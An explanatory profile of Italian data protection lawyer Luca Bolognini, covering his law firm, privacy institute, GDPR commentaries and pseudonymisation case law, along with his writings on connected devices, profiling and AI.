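# Luca Bolognini, Italian Privacy Lawyer: His Career, His Books and How He Came to Write on AI

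## Legal training, law firm and the Institute for Privacy

Luca Bolognini (born 1979) is an Italian lawyer who specialises in data protection, the law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. He and Paolo Balboni founded the law firm ICT Legal Consulting (ICTLC) in 2011. He was also the long-time president of the Istituto Italiano per la Privacy e la Valorizzazione dei Dati (the Institute), a research centre that began work in Rome in 2008. He writes legal reference works and short books for general readers. Several of the short books deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technology.

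AI systems learn from data, much of it about people, and organisations use them to make decisions about people. Both activities fall under data protection law, which existed well before any statute written for AI. In the interview *Intelligenza artificiale* (Diocesi di Cremona, 2019), Bolognini predicted that data protection would increasingly become "the law of artificial intelligence", because it governs the data that the machines need. He also knows the technology from working with companies that buy it. In *A.I. – Artificial Insanity*, a pamphlet on digital rights, Bolognini (2018) wrote that he was then advising on connected devices in finance, industry and retail. He complained that so many firms were involved in each system that working out who was liable for what was almost hopeless.

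### The law he works with

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, according to *Privacy*, a page by IGF Italia, the Italian branch of the Internet Governance Forum, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds organisations in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. In 2018, Bolognini doubted that its reach outside the EU would mean much in practice. He wrote that a German or Spanish authority would struggle to fine a company in Indonesia if that country declined to help.

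Most duties under the GDPR fall on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A supermarket that runs a loyalty card is a controller, while a company that stores the card data on the supermarket's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. Under the principle of accountability, controllers must comply with the rules and be able to show the authorities that they have done so. To show this, controllers need contracts, risk assessments and internal procedures, and drafting these is a good part of the work of a firm like ICTLC.

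The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, usually called "the Garante", enforces data protection law in Italy. Its legal basis goes back to a law of 31 December 1996, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*. The Garante can order organisations to change how they handle data, and it describes itself as independent of government. Parliament elects its four members for seven years, and these elections are an obvious time for people to press their views on data policy.

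### Education and early career

Bolognini took his law degree at the University of Bologna. He belongs to the Rome bar and is also admitted to plead before Italy's Supreme Court. These facts come from Legal 500's *Luca Bolognini*, a law-firm directory profile whose text ICTLC supplied. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but the profile gives no date for the degree or either admission and lists no job before 2008. Rubbettino's *Robot troppo umani, umani troppo artificiali* (2018), a publisher's note for a Milan book event, gives his year of birth as 1979, so he was 28 or 29 when the Institute opened. It is unclear what he did between university and then.

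In the 2018 pamphlet, Bolognini wrote that his background was in administrative and constitutional law and that he did not specialise in civil or labour law. Administrative law governs what public authorities may do to people, and constitutional law sets the limits of power. He linked this background to his emphasis on how AI shifts power and his lesser concern about its effect on jobs. He thought too much attention had gone to who pays when a self-driving car crashes, a question civil lawyers tend to ask, and he asked instead who gives the orders.

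According to ICTLC, Bolognini holds the CIPP/E, a European qualification from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), and a privacy officer's certificate from the testing company TÜV Italia.

### ICT Legal Consulting

Balboni, Bolognini's partner in the firm, holds a doctorate and teaches at Maastricht University. The In-House Lawyer's *Firm Showcase*, an early profile of the firm, gives its founding year as 2011 and lists 16 lawyers and two cybersecurity advisers in the Italian offices. The firm then had offices in Milan, Bologna, Rome and Amsterdam. The profile is undated, but it must predate the GDPR's adoption in 2016 because Balboni was still advising on the Commission's proposal for the law.

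The firm has grown a good deal since. Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity 2025*, a guide from the legal directory Chambers, count more than 80 professionals. They list offices in eleven countries, including Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Australia, and partner firms or professionals in 56 more. Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues (2026), in *Technology M and A 2026*, again give a staff of over 80, with a network in more than 65 jurisdictions. These are the firm's own figures, and "professionals" is a wider category than lawyers, so the 80 is not directly comparable with the earlier 16. Bolognini is also a co-founder and shareholder of two sister companies, ICTLC SpA, which does data compliance consulting, and ICT Cyber Consulting, which works on cybersecurity.

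The legal directories' reviews are better evidence of the firm's daily work than its marketing. Chambers describes a practice in data processing agreements, GDPR compliance, regulatory work, and software and licence contracts. It highlights ICTLC's work for the carmaker Stellantis as external data protection office in connection with a "Privacy Hotline". In another review, Chambers reports that the firm designed privacy agreements between Samsung group companies for Samsung Electronics Italia. That work also covered the handling of data subject requests, in which individuals use their legal right to see, correct or delete the data a company holds on them. Legal 500 names Balboni and Bolognini as joint heads of the practice and lists clients including Prada, Barilla, A.C. Milan, MSC Cruises and the bank BNL. It also says that ICTLC serves the fashion company Guess as European data protection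 officer, a role that involves monitoring an organisation's compliance from within or under contract.

Besides this work for large companies, Bolognini advises publicly funded researchers. In November 2018, Rubbettino described him as an ethics adviser to projects on smart cities, big data and connected objects under Horizon 2020, then the EU's research funding programme. An ethics adviser on such a project reviews, among other things, how the researchers plan to use people's data.

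Bolognini has a high standing among Italian privacy lawyers, though his Chambers rankings are hard to date. Chambers sorts lawyers into numbered bands, with Band 1 the highest. One of its pages lists him in Band 1 for data protection and Band 2 for information technology, with Balboni one band lower in each. The page with the Samsung work also lists him in Band 2 for information technology, but for data protection it gives him only a "Spotlight" listing, which is outside the numbered bands. A third page, which includes a biography he supplied, lists him in Band 2 in a single field. None of the pages gives an edition year, but they are probably from different editions, with the Band 1 page the most recent.

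In the profile it gave to Legal 500, his firm, ICTLC, claims that he was ranked as a "leading individual" every year from 2020 to 2024, listed as a recommended lawyer from 2016 to 2024, and ranked by Chambers Europe from 2022 to 2024. His own biography for Chambers leaves 2019 out of the recommended years. These rankings measure reputation with clients and peers. Clients quoted by Chambers praise his "business-oriented pragmatism" and his understanding of commercial priorities. His later warnings about machines therefore come from a lawyer whom companies hire to get technology projects through.

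### The Institute and the idea of putting data to use

The Italian Institute for Privacy grew out of a scandal in the spring of 2008, when the Italian government released citizens' tax returns, so that anyone could look up what a neighbour had declared. On 19 June "a group of prominent Italian privacy advocates and jurists" announced the new think tank in a statement from Rome, distributed by PR Newswire. Bolognini called the release of the returns "a fundamental breach of trust". The news service of the IAPP, a trade association, picked up the story the same month in *Italian Privacy Institute Launched* (2008). Neither text names the other founders. Both call Bolognini the spokesman, but the biographies in the Chambers guides list him as president since 2008, and he may well have been both.

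The founding statement is almost entirely about defending privacy. It declares privacy a basic human right and holds internet companies responsible for their customers' privacy. It also says governments must keep public databases safe and must not intrude without proper cause and due process. The founders also pointed to a recent recommendation by the EU's data protection authorities that search engines keep personal data for no more than six months.

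By 2018 the Institute had added "e la Valorizzazione dei Dati" to its name. *Valorizzazione*, which has no exact English equivalent, means bringing out the worth of something, as when Italians restore a neglected monument and open it to visitors. Applied to personal data, it means that the data should do some good in medical research, public services or business, as well as being safe. For example, if the only aim is to protect a hospital's old patient records, the best outcome is that they never leak and the hospital deletes them as soon as it can. On the Institute's view, it is also a loss if no researcher ever learns anything from them, and the lawyer's task is to find conditions under which the research can go ahead.

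In the 2019 interview, Bolognini said that some of the GDPR's principles could outlaw any analysis of big data if officials read them too rigidly. He argued that a legal "fundamentalism" that blocks research and free enterprise in advance is as dangerous as the denial of privacy. He still wanted legal limits on innovation, and admitted that he had no formula for the balance. The GDPR's full title gives him some support, since it covers both the protection of individuals and the free movement of personal data.

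The obvious objection to the argument for *valorizzazione* is that it favours companies, which already want to use more data and can afford lawyers to argue for it, while the people whom the data describe rarely have anyone to represent them. According to the University of Pavia's *Conventions* page on its partner bodies, the Institute is funded by individuals, associations, law firms and multinational companies, and by the European Commission through Horizon 2020 projects such as PRIVACY FLAG and ANITA. It also shared leadership with ICTLC, at least in the firm's early years, when Balboni ran the Institute's cloud computing section and its foreign affairs. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the Institute is not a consumer group, and its funders include the kind of company that stands to benefit.

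The Institute is a study centre that also offers training. One lecturer has sat on its scientific committee since 2009, according to a curriculum vitae at the Rome university Luiss. It runs a course for "Data Protection Designers" and keeps a numbered register of those who pass. Number 294 is also a fellow of the Institute, according to a curriculum vitae at the University of Trieste (2026). Istituto Italiano Privacy's *Data Intermediaries Alliance (DIA)* (2024) announces a second think tank. Data intermediaries are organisations that stand between those who hold data and those who want to use it, so the subject is a fairly pure form of *valorizzazione*.

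The Institute has also tried to influence the regulator. In February 2019, with the Garante's board due for replacement that spring or summer, Bolognini said the Institute was drafting a long document of ideas and strategies for 2019 to 2026, to be given to Parliament and then to the new board. He wanted board members who understood AI, connected objects and big data, and who knew the industries doing the research. He thought the Garante would have to act in a world run by algorithms, and that its position was almost constitutional because its authority derives from the EU treaties.

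Parliament took over a year longer than he had expected. The new board first met on 29 July 2020 and chose the jurist Pasquale Stanzione as its president, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*. It is unclear whether the Institute's proposals influenced the choice. One member, Guido Scorza, resigned around the start of 2026, and in July Stanzione was still urging Parliament to fill the seat, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. The whole board's term ends in 2027, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm notes in *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026).

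Bolognini has probably stepped down as president of the Institute, but the sources conflict. Federprivacy's *Innovazione responsabile e compliance per la sostenibilita' della trasformazione digitale* (2025), the programme of a privacy conference in Arezzo, still lists him as president on 6 June 2025, on two panels that each include a sitting member of the Garante. An undated author page, Chambers' *About Luca Bolognini*, calls him "former president and now president emeritus". Yet his biography in the 2026 guide to technology deals by Balboni and colleagues, also a Chambers publication, describes him as the current president. The two biographies are otherwise nearly identical, which suggests that only one was updated. The emeritus title is unlikely to be a mistake, so he most likely gave up the presidency after June 2025. Neither biography dates the change or names a successor.

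### Certification, the Venice conference and cyberbullying

Outside the firm and the Institute, Bolognini's most technical post is at Europrivacy, a scheme that certifies whether an organisation's handling of data meets the GDPR. A controller can use this outside assessment to support its claim of accountability. According to his firm, ICTLC, he co-chairs the scheme's international board of senior experts, and Balboni also sits on the Europrivacy board.

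According to the profile, he also co-founded the Privacy Symposium, a yearly conference in Venice. Independent sources confirm that the conference takes place, but not that he helped start it. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD (2026), took part in the edition of 20 to 24 April 2026 and called it a "leading international event". The Serbian data protection commissioner's office, in Poverenik's *Fifth Venice Privacy Symposium* (2026), reported several hundred participants from regulators, universities and multinationals. The organisers' circle is small: the certification scheme Europrivacy announced its support for the conference in *Register now*, an invitation to the same edition. Europrivacy promised over 100 sessions with more than 400 speakers. An undated speaker page, *Luca Bolognini*, lists him in ten items on the conference programme.

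In 2017 he founded the CNAC, a national centre against cyberbullying, with support from companies and law firms. ICTLC is again the only source for this, and the firm gives no details of what the centre has done since. He has kept a general interest in the subject, and one of his two panels at Arezzo in 2025 was about teaching privacy to schoolchildren.

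## Commentaries, books and teaching on data law

Bolognini has published more than ten legal volumes as author or editor, according to his biography at CPDP, a yearly data protection conference in Brussels. Most were published by Giuffrè (now Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre), a law publisher in Milan. The earliest on his list is a 2009 guide to privacy rules for lawyers and private investigators.

### The commentaries

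A commentary is a reference book for lawyers that goes through a law article by article, explaining what each rule means, how courts and authorities have interpreted it, and where its meaning is unclear. A company lawyer might use one to check whether the firm may email old customers about a new product. Judges and regulators also consult them. A new law has no rulings yet, so the first commentaries can affect how people apply it.

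Bolognini wrote *Il Regolamento Privacy Europeo* (2016), a commentary on the GDPR, with Enrico Pelino, a fellow lawyer, and Camilla Bistolfi. They arranged it by topic, each with a summary of the rule, a comment and sometimes examples. Pelino wrote the parts on what counts as personal data and on the rights of individuals. Bolognini covered the basic principles, pseudonymised data and "legitimate interest", a legal ground on which a controller may use data without consent if the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh its own. A company needs these parts when it wants to do something new with data it already holds. Bistolfi wrote on accountability and on building data protection into products from the start. She presented the "Data Protection Designer", the subject of the Institute's course, as a new profession.

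Bolognini's Legal 500 profile lists the book as the first Italian commentary on the GDPR. The CPDP biography describes it as "the first Italian complete commentary", which allows for earlier partial ones. Either claim is plausible, since the book came out in the same year as the law. But both probably come from Bolognini or his firm, and neither source gives the month of publication.

Bolognini and Pelino later directed a much larger work, *Codice della Disciplina Privacy*, which covers the GDPR and all the Italian privacy laws. The first edition (2019) had 1,454 pages, according to The Legal 500's *Avv Luca Bolognini*, an earlier version of his profile. A second edition followed in 2024. Italian lawyers need the EU and national rules side by side because the GDPR leaves some choices to each country. Italy rewrote much of its Privacy Code in 2018 to fit the GDPR, and Bolognini also lists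 a separate book on that reform.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

His legal reasoning is easiest to follow on pseudonymisation, a term that the GDPR brought into EU data protection law. It means processing data so that they can be tied to a person only with extra information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. Anonymous data are data that nobody can reasonably tie to a person at all, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Take a shop with three customers, all invented:

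| Name | Code | Town | Born | Monthly spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Rossi | 7K2 | Cremona | 1984 | €62 |
| Marco Bianchi | Q19 | Lodi | 1951 | €18 |
| Sara Conti | M04 | Cremona | 1987 | €70 |

The shop pseudonymises the table by removing the names from the analyst's copy and locking away the list that matches names to codes. The analyst can still follow customer Q19 from month to month. Anyone with the list can identify Q19 as Marco Bianchi. A neighbour who knows that Marco shops there and was born in 1951 can also identify him, so the shop would also have to make the towns and birth years less precise.

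To anonymise the table, the shop could keep only the average spend, €50. With three customers, even that is unsafe, because Anna and Sara could subtract their combined spending from the total of €150 and learn that Marco spends €18. With 30,000 customers, the average would not reveal what anyone spends, but the shop could no longer follow individual customers over time.

It is easy to anonymise data badly, and Pelino's part of the 2016 commentary discusses a well-known example. The internet company AOL published users' search queries with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon traced one user from her searches.

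In *Pseudonymization and impacts of Big (personal/anonymous) Data processing*, published in *Computer Law & Security Review*, Bolognini and Bistolfi (2017) argued that pseudonymisation lowers the risk of re-identification and helps controllers comply with the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble contains a similar statement, so the claim is not a bold one. It matters for big data, where companies want to analyse information they collected for another purpose. Asking every customer for fresh consent is slow, and full anonymisation often removes the information the analyst wants. Pseudonymisation is a middle option in which the analyst sees only codes. The analysis then intrudes less on each customer, and the controller can more easily show that its legitimate interest outweighs the customers' interests.

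Regulators have since accepted most of this. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. The EDPB agreed that the technique can make it easier to rely on legitimate interest and to reuse data for a compatible purpose, if the controller meets all the other requirements, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*.

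The guidelines also made pseudonymisation more demanding. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB advises on pseudonymisation for GDPR compliance* (2025) sets out three steps the controller must take: change the data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without extra information, keep that information separate, and take measures to stop people from combining the two. The controller must also define a "pseudonymisation domain", the setting in which nobody should be able to re-identify anyone, and guarantee that the data do not leave it. In the shop, this domain might be the analyst's department. Privacy Laws & Business objects that a guarantee is stricter than the "reasonable likelihood" test elsewhere in the guidelines, and that companies still have no clear way to tell whether their method works.

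The courts soon overtook the draft on one point, the EDPB's view that data remain personal if the controller or anyone else can link them back to an individual. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided *EDPS v SRB*, which arose from the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the respondents it would. Several respondents complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

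According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), the judges held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. If the recipient cannot identify anyone, the data may not be personal in the recipient's hands. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because the duty to inform depends on what the controller knows when it collects the data. The case concerned the law for EU institutions, which has the same definition of personal data as the GDPR. If the shop sends its coded table to an outside agency that has no way to get the list of names, the table remains personal data for the shop but may be anonymous for the agency. The shop must tell its customers about the agency in advance.

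Lawyers call this a "relative" approach to personal data, as in Chiara's case note *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025). In July 2026 the EDPB adopted this approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation, which will replace a 2014 opinion (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

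These changes make pseudonymisation more useful to companies than Bolognini and Bistolfi had claimed. They presented it as a safeguard for a controller that remains subject to the GDPR, but it can now sometimes mean that the GDPR does not apply to the recipient of the data. In the 2016 commentary, Pelino headed one passage "personal data in an absolute, not relative, sense", which appears to be the view the Court rejected nine years later.

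### Privacy and the regulation of markets

Several of Bolognini's books cover the overlap between privacy law and market regulation. An early example is *Next Privacy* (2010), published by the business publisher RCS Etas. In 2021 he edited *Privacy e libero mercato digitale* ("Privacy and the free digital market"), on how data protection interacts with industry-specific rules and how to balance the two.

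A year later, Bolognini (2022) put the argument for such a balance plainly in *El Arte de la Privacidad*, the Spanish edition of *L'Arte della Privacy*. He wrote that data protection cannot be the only right people have in a given situation, and that their other rights affect how much weight it should get. A lawyer who checks a project against the GDPR alone may therefore reach the wrong answer. The argument can help a company that pleads its freedom to do business, or a customer who has a consumer or competition claim as well as a privacy one.

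Recent EU law has made privacy and competition law hard to separate. Bolognini, Pelino and Marco Scialdone directed a 2023 volume on the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest of them. Although the Digital Markets Act is about market power, it also contains a privacy rule that bars those companies from combining a user's personal data across their services without consent. In January 2025, at the meeting where it adopted the pseudonymisation guidelines, the EDPB also approved a paper on how privacy and competition authorities should cooperate.

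*Privacy e diritto dei dati sanitari* (2024), which Bolognini edited with S. Zipponi, covers health data and the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing medical records across borders and opening health data to researchers. The scheme, which sets legal conditions for research, is close to the Institute's idea of *valorizzazione*.

### Books for general readers

*L'Arte della Privacy* ("The Art of Privacy", 2022) and *Diritto Dipinto* ("Painted Law", 2023) differ from his legal commentaries. Bolognini collects paintings. In the preamble to the first book, he describes himself as a prisoner of his own speciality who spent the pandemic lockdowns in front of a screen and began to look at the pictures on his walls. He thought that privacy experts risked suffocating in technicalities, and he warned that anyone looking for a manual would be disappointed.

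The opening chapter's main metaphor is a landscape that the viewer can take in only from a few steps back. Bolognini also uses a car journey to explain the principles of the GDPR. The purpose of the processing is the destination. Data minimisation means taking the shortest route, and the limit on storage means taking the quickest. Transparency is clean windows and headlights in the dark, security is a roadworthy car with seat belts, and accountability is having the papers to prove all this. But he adds that a driver may swerve to avoid a crash or speed because of a medical emergency, and a speed camera would record only the offence.

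Bolognini makes the legal argument that nobody can judge a use of data without its context. He gives the example of people who tell a company to stop sending them advertising. The rule on storage seems to require the company to delete their details. But if it does, it may buy or collect the same addresses again and write to the same people. To respect their wishes, it has to keep a list of those who objected.

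In another, more debatable example, he writes that very invasive personalised marketing may look like spam but turn out to be the performance of a contract that the customer asked for. That argument works for someone who signed up for tailored offers. It is much harder to make for an ordinary service funded by advertising, because the Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about Meta that the use of data must be objectively indispensable to the contract. A lawyer who always looks at the wider context can use it to excuse what most clients do. Bolognini recognises this danger and says he does not mean the optical illusions in which a pettifogging lawyer might delight.

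The second chapter opens with an eighteenth-century Venetian painting of a nobleman kneeling before a lady while a maid spies on them from behind a door. Bolognini uses the maid to explain Article 115 of the Italian Privacy Code, which requires domestic workers to keep quiet about the family's life. It also requires employers to respect the dignity and moral freedom of people who work from home. The article attracted little notice for almost two decades, until the lockdowns of 2020 sent much of the country home to work.

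The book also gives the best account of how he works. He prefers to interview managers live because he thinks an emailed questionnaire would not be enough, and he sometimes notes their gestures and expressions. He then leaves the material alone for a few days, which he admits a client could mistake for negligence. The result is a "gap analysis", which lists everything the company does with data, the applicable rules, the failings, the likely penalties and the recommended fixes.

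Bolognini's *Diritto Dipinto* appeared in English as *Painted Privacy* (Bolognini, 2024). According to the publisher's description, it collects 53 reflections that he wrote weekly over a year. It draws on art from Tintoretto to Klimt and Kandinsky, as well as music and poetry. The publisher promotes *The art of privacy* as "a classic of legal literature". The regional council of Tuscany hosted an online presentation of its Italian edition in February 2022, according to the council's invitation, *Il diritto e l’arte della privacy nell’era data driven* (Consiglio regionale della Toscana, 2022). Bolognini has also invented a card game and video game called *DATA! The game*.

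### Teaching and the Giuffrè portal

Bolognini has taught alongside his legal practice, mostly at postgraduate level. His longest post with definite dates was at the University of Teramo, where he taught privacy law from 2010 to 2019 at the school that prepares law graduates for the legal professions. The dates come from his law firm's profile of him, which lists no professorship.

The same profile lists many master's courses he has taught on over roughly the past ten years, but doesn't give a date for each. Those in Italy include big data at Luiss, cybersecurity at Rome Tor Vergata and the work of data protection officers at the Politecnico di Milano. Abroad, he has taught at Maastricht, on a Geneva course about connected objects and on a medical informatics degree at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences. Two of the Italian courses are about AI. The one at the Università Europea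 di Roma covers AI and the law and ethics of emerging technologies, and the one at Link Campus University covers building trust in "human-centric" AI.

He has also helped to run the IUS Privacy Portal, an online service from Giuffrè, with Rosario Imperiali. It is unclear whether he still does. His firm's profile lists him as scientific director since 2023, with no end date, while his speaker page for the Venice conference lists him as coordinator of the portal's scientific committee from 2023 to 2025. The undated Chambers author page states that he "directs" the portal. This page is probably the newest of the three, because only it lists him as president emeritus of the Institute, so its present tense is some evidence that he stayed on. However, the end date on the speaker page suggests that he did not expect to keep the post. He may have left the committee and remained as director, but none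 of the three profiles mentions this.

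## From profiling and connected objects to artificial intelligence

Bolognini came to AI through the Internet of Things (IoT), the network of everyday objects that carry sensors and exchange data online. In his 2018 pamphlet, he estimated that 80% of his work was for businesses, some of which were installing such objects. He spent the other 20% on the legal protection of individuals, as a scholar and an adviser to EU research projects.

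One of these projects was Privacy Flag, which built tools for ordinary people to check how websites, phone apps and connected devices handle their data. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the project's publications under *Enabling Crowd-sourcing based privacy protection*, including his article with Bistolfi on pseudonymisation and two conference papers he wrote with other project members.

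### People who never use the device

In 2016 Bolognini and Bistolfi published a book chapter on how connected objects affect privacy. He presented its main ideas at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (Bolognini 2018, *Challenges of the Internet Of Things*). He argued that the GDPR assumes that the data subject, its term for the person the data describe, is "interactive". Such a person opens an account, receives a privacy notice and perhaps ticks a box.

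Connected objects also record people who never accepted their terms. Suppose two parents accept the terms of a voice-controlled speaker when they set it up in their living room. A plumber who comes to mend the radiator may never notice the speaker, but its microphone can still pick up his voice. Bolognini calls such people "non-users" and considers them out of reach, because nobody can inform them or ask for their consent.

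This slightly overstates the gap in the law. Consent is only one of six legal grounds in the GDPR, so the speaker's maker could try to rely on legitimate interest, and the family could warn the plumber. But legitimate interest depends partly on what people reasonably expect, and few people expect objects in a stranger's home to listen to them. The practical problem is real and grows with the number of sensors.

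He also worried that connected objects can combine their data into "cross-profiles", and that a device's unique identifier can be used to identify its owner. If a shop's sensors log the same phone every Saturday, the shop can recognise a returning customer without knowing the customer's name.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private and family life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Bolognini wanted to merge the two rights for connected objects, because a device that processes data in someone's bedroom or inside someone's body also intrudes on private life. He first called the merged right "data protecy", and he still used that term in January 2019 in *Building Trust in a Connected World*, a set of slides about smart cities (Bolognini, 2019). Later that year, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic systems, profiling & data protection* replaced it with "personal effects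 protection" (Bolognini, 2019).

The second name is better because "personal effects" normally means belongings, and he wanted the law to cover what connected belongings do to people as well as what they record. The GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks of dangerous processing in advance. He thought these assessments should cover more than data security, because some processing could be "perfectly lawful, legitimate, secure but, still, not safe". In the pamphlet he imagines an AI system that muddles a patient's data and injects twice the right dose of insulin. A check on security alone could miss this danger because it involves no hacker or leak.

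### Visors, labels and crowds

His best-known remedy is 3D privacy, by which he means physical tools that shield people from sensors. His examples include visors that hide the face from cameras, scarves that spoil paparazzi photos, privacy screens, phone passcodes and a "personal antiradar". He meant them for non-users as well as users, since anyone can wear a visor without having agreed to anything.

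In the 2016 chapter, he and Bistolfi would have allowed devices that mislead sensors only in strictly private settings. This limit is sensible, because a device used in the street might also mislead a car's sensors. But it removes much of the benefit for non-users, who often meet other people's sensors in streets, shops and offices. 3D privacy also leaves the trouble and expense to the people the sensors record. One of his examples, the biometric password, works only if a device first records a fingerprint or a face.

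He called his second remedy "crowd-privacy", and Privacy Flag was the attempt to build it. The project had 11 European partners, according to CORDIS. Users could report and assess risks through a phone app, a browser add-on and a website, all connected to one database. CORDIS's *A bottom-up approach to privacy protection* explains the theory that companies would treat data better if a community of users named the worst offenders and avoided them. Companies could also pay for a risk analysis. The coordinator, Ioannis Chochliouros of the Greek telecoms operator OTE, thought about 200,000 websites and 4,000 apps might become customers if the project could win over 1% of the website market and 5% of the app market. CORDIS describes the tools as ready for large-scale use but gives no figures for actual users or customers, so there is little evidence that pressure from users made companies treat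 data better.

Bolognini also wanted labels on targeted content, like the list of ingredients on food. Someone who saw an advertisement for sleeping pills could check the label and learn, for example, that the advertiser had targeted people who browse after two in the morning. He proposed doing this through an industry code of conduct and a browser add-on. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes a similar requirement, obliging online platforms to tell users the main criteria used to target each advertisement they see.

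For smart cities, he suggested "automated probes" that would check compliance continuously and feed into GDPR certificates. An ordinary audit only shows how a system behaved at the time, so it is of little use for a system that changes every week. He also thought blockchains, shared records that are hard to alter, could log what objects send one another.

### The pamphlet

Rubbettino published the pamphlet in Italian as *Follia artificiale* and in English as *A.I. – Artificial Insanity*. It came out in 2018, though some profiles date it to 2019. Bolognini's extract gives the date as 12 July 2018, and a shop listing for the English e-book gives 29 June. Rubbettino presented the Italian edition at the Milan stock exchange that November.

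In the 2019 interview on the Diocesi di Cremona website, Bolognini said he wanted to look at AI from a "pathological" point of view, as one might study the disorders of a human mind, and to examine how people lose their bearings when they use it. He thought AI could replace thought, will and choice, whereas earlier machines had replaced human action.

The book is short and often silly. The publisher's blurb describes Bolognini's English edition as "politically incorrect", and it includes a tirade against know-alls on social media and a fantasy about neurotic refrigerators. He repeats the story that Facebook shut down two chatbots for inventing a language, admits that the truth was duller, and then tells readers to expect similar things to really happen. Passages like this aren't evidence of anything, but the book is much stronger on profiling, where he knows the law.

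He prepared an English extract for members of the European AI Alliance, the European Commission's discussion forum on AI. It contains three of the nine chapters, on intelligent objects, profiling and human control of machines. In his later 2019 slides, he recommended the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group had published that April. It is unclear whether anyone in the group had read his extract.

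### Two steps in profiling

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things like health, behaviour or performance at work. Bolognini wrote that he nearly fell off his chair when he read this. He complained that the list of aspects amounted to "whatever", and that the definition described "dossiering", or compiling files on people.

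Bolognini divides the process into two steps. A lender considering an application from a woman called Giulia, for example, first gathers data on her rent, job and shopping, which is dossiering. It then assigns her to a category such as "young tenants, high risk", along with thousands of other people. Only the second step is profiling in his strict sense, and he considers it the more dangerous.

He argues that putting people into categories strips away what makes each of them unique. He compares people reduced to categories to the playing-card soldiers in *Alice in Wonderland*, and says it is far easier to violate the rights of a flat, "less human" group than those of a full individual. His main example is the Nazi concentration camps, where coloured triangles marked prisoners as members of groups such as Jews, homosexuals and political opponents. In his view, this history is the main reason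 Europe has privacy law.

Bolognini sees a danger even in profiling by an online shop, which may seem nothing like a concentration camp, because businesses and democratic governments make mistakes, governments can often demand access to private databases, and a peaceful country can change quickly. The point about databases is the strongest, because a later government with other aims could use a file that a company built to sell shoes. It is also a reason to worry about collecting the data in the first place, since officials who want to sort people by religion need records of religion, and sorting is harder when fewer such records exist.

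He accepted that profiling can help prevent terrorist attacks and did not want to ban it, but he wanted stronger safeguards against the state. Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that machines make alone, but he objected that it allows exceptions in areas such as tax inspection, policing and national security. He therefore called for constitutional rules that would make public bodies disclose their algorithms and take responsibility for them. An Italian court had moved in this direction in 2017, when it ruled against a ministry that had kept secret the algorithm behind a national recruitment exam.

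Bolognini's own example of an airline ticket is hard to classify under the distinction between the two steps. A website has tracked two customers' behaviour and classed User X as a free spender and User Y as poor, mean or modest in taste. It offers them the same seat at the same moment but at different prices, say €130 for X and €90 for Y. Bolognini treats this as a harm of profiling, but then remarks that it "is more about dossiering", because the website tailors the price to the individual.

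The website most likely predicts that X will pay €130 by comparing him with earlier customers who behaved in the same way and using the prices they accepted. This puts X into a group, even if the group has no name and changes every minute, so pricing of this sort does include the second step. The website could instead rely on X's own history, if he had paid about €130 for each of his last five flights. X would then not be in a group, but he would still pay €40 more than Y for the same seat.

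So either the ticket involves categories, or a file on one person is enough to treat that person unfairly. The two steps are still a useful checklist, since a lawyer should ask both what data a company holds and what it infers from them. But the example does not support ranking the second step above the first. It also weakens his complaint about the GDPR, whose definition of profiling includes evaluation and prediction and so covers both versions of the ticket price.

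Bolognini's second example, which leads more directly to AI, involves two people who love sports cars, one who likes tough talk and one who prefers tenderness. He expected advertisers to study how each of them writes, then sell the same car to the first in an aggressive tone and to the second in a gentle one. He called this "digital circumvention". In 2018 a copywriter would have had to draft each version, but a language model can now write one for every reader at almost no cost.

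### The GDPR's principles under strain

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles for all processing of personal data. In his later 2019 slides, Bolognini put a short question about AI or big data beside each principle. A hospital that trains a system to predict which patients will need to return illustrates the point of these questions.

Transparency means telling people how the hospital uses their data. He asked how this could work with deep learning, whose results are hard to explain, and with algorithms that companies keep secret. He also raised the problem of "newborn data", apparently meaning facts that a system infers about people without their knowledge, such as a patient's likely relapse. Data minimisation means using no more data than the purpose requires, but developers may not know which details matter until they have tried many. Under purpose limitation, the hospital may not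 reuse data in ways incompatible with the original purpose. It collected its records to treat patients but may now want to combine them with data from elsewhere.

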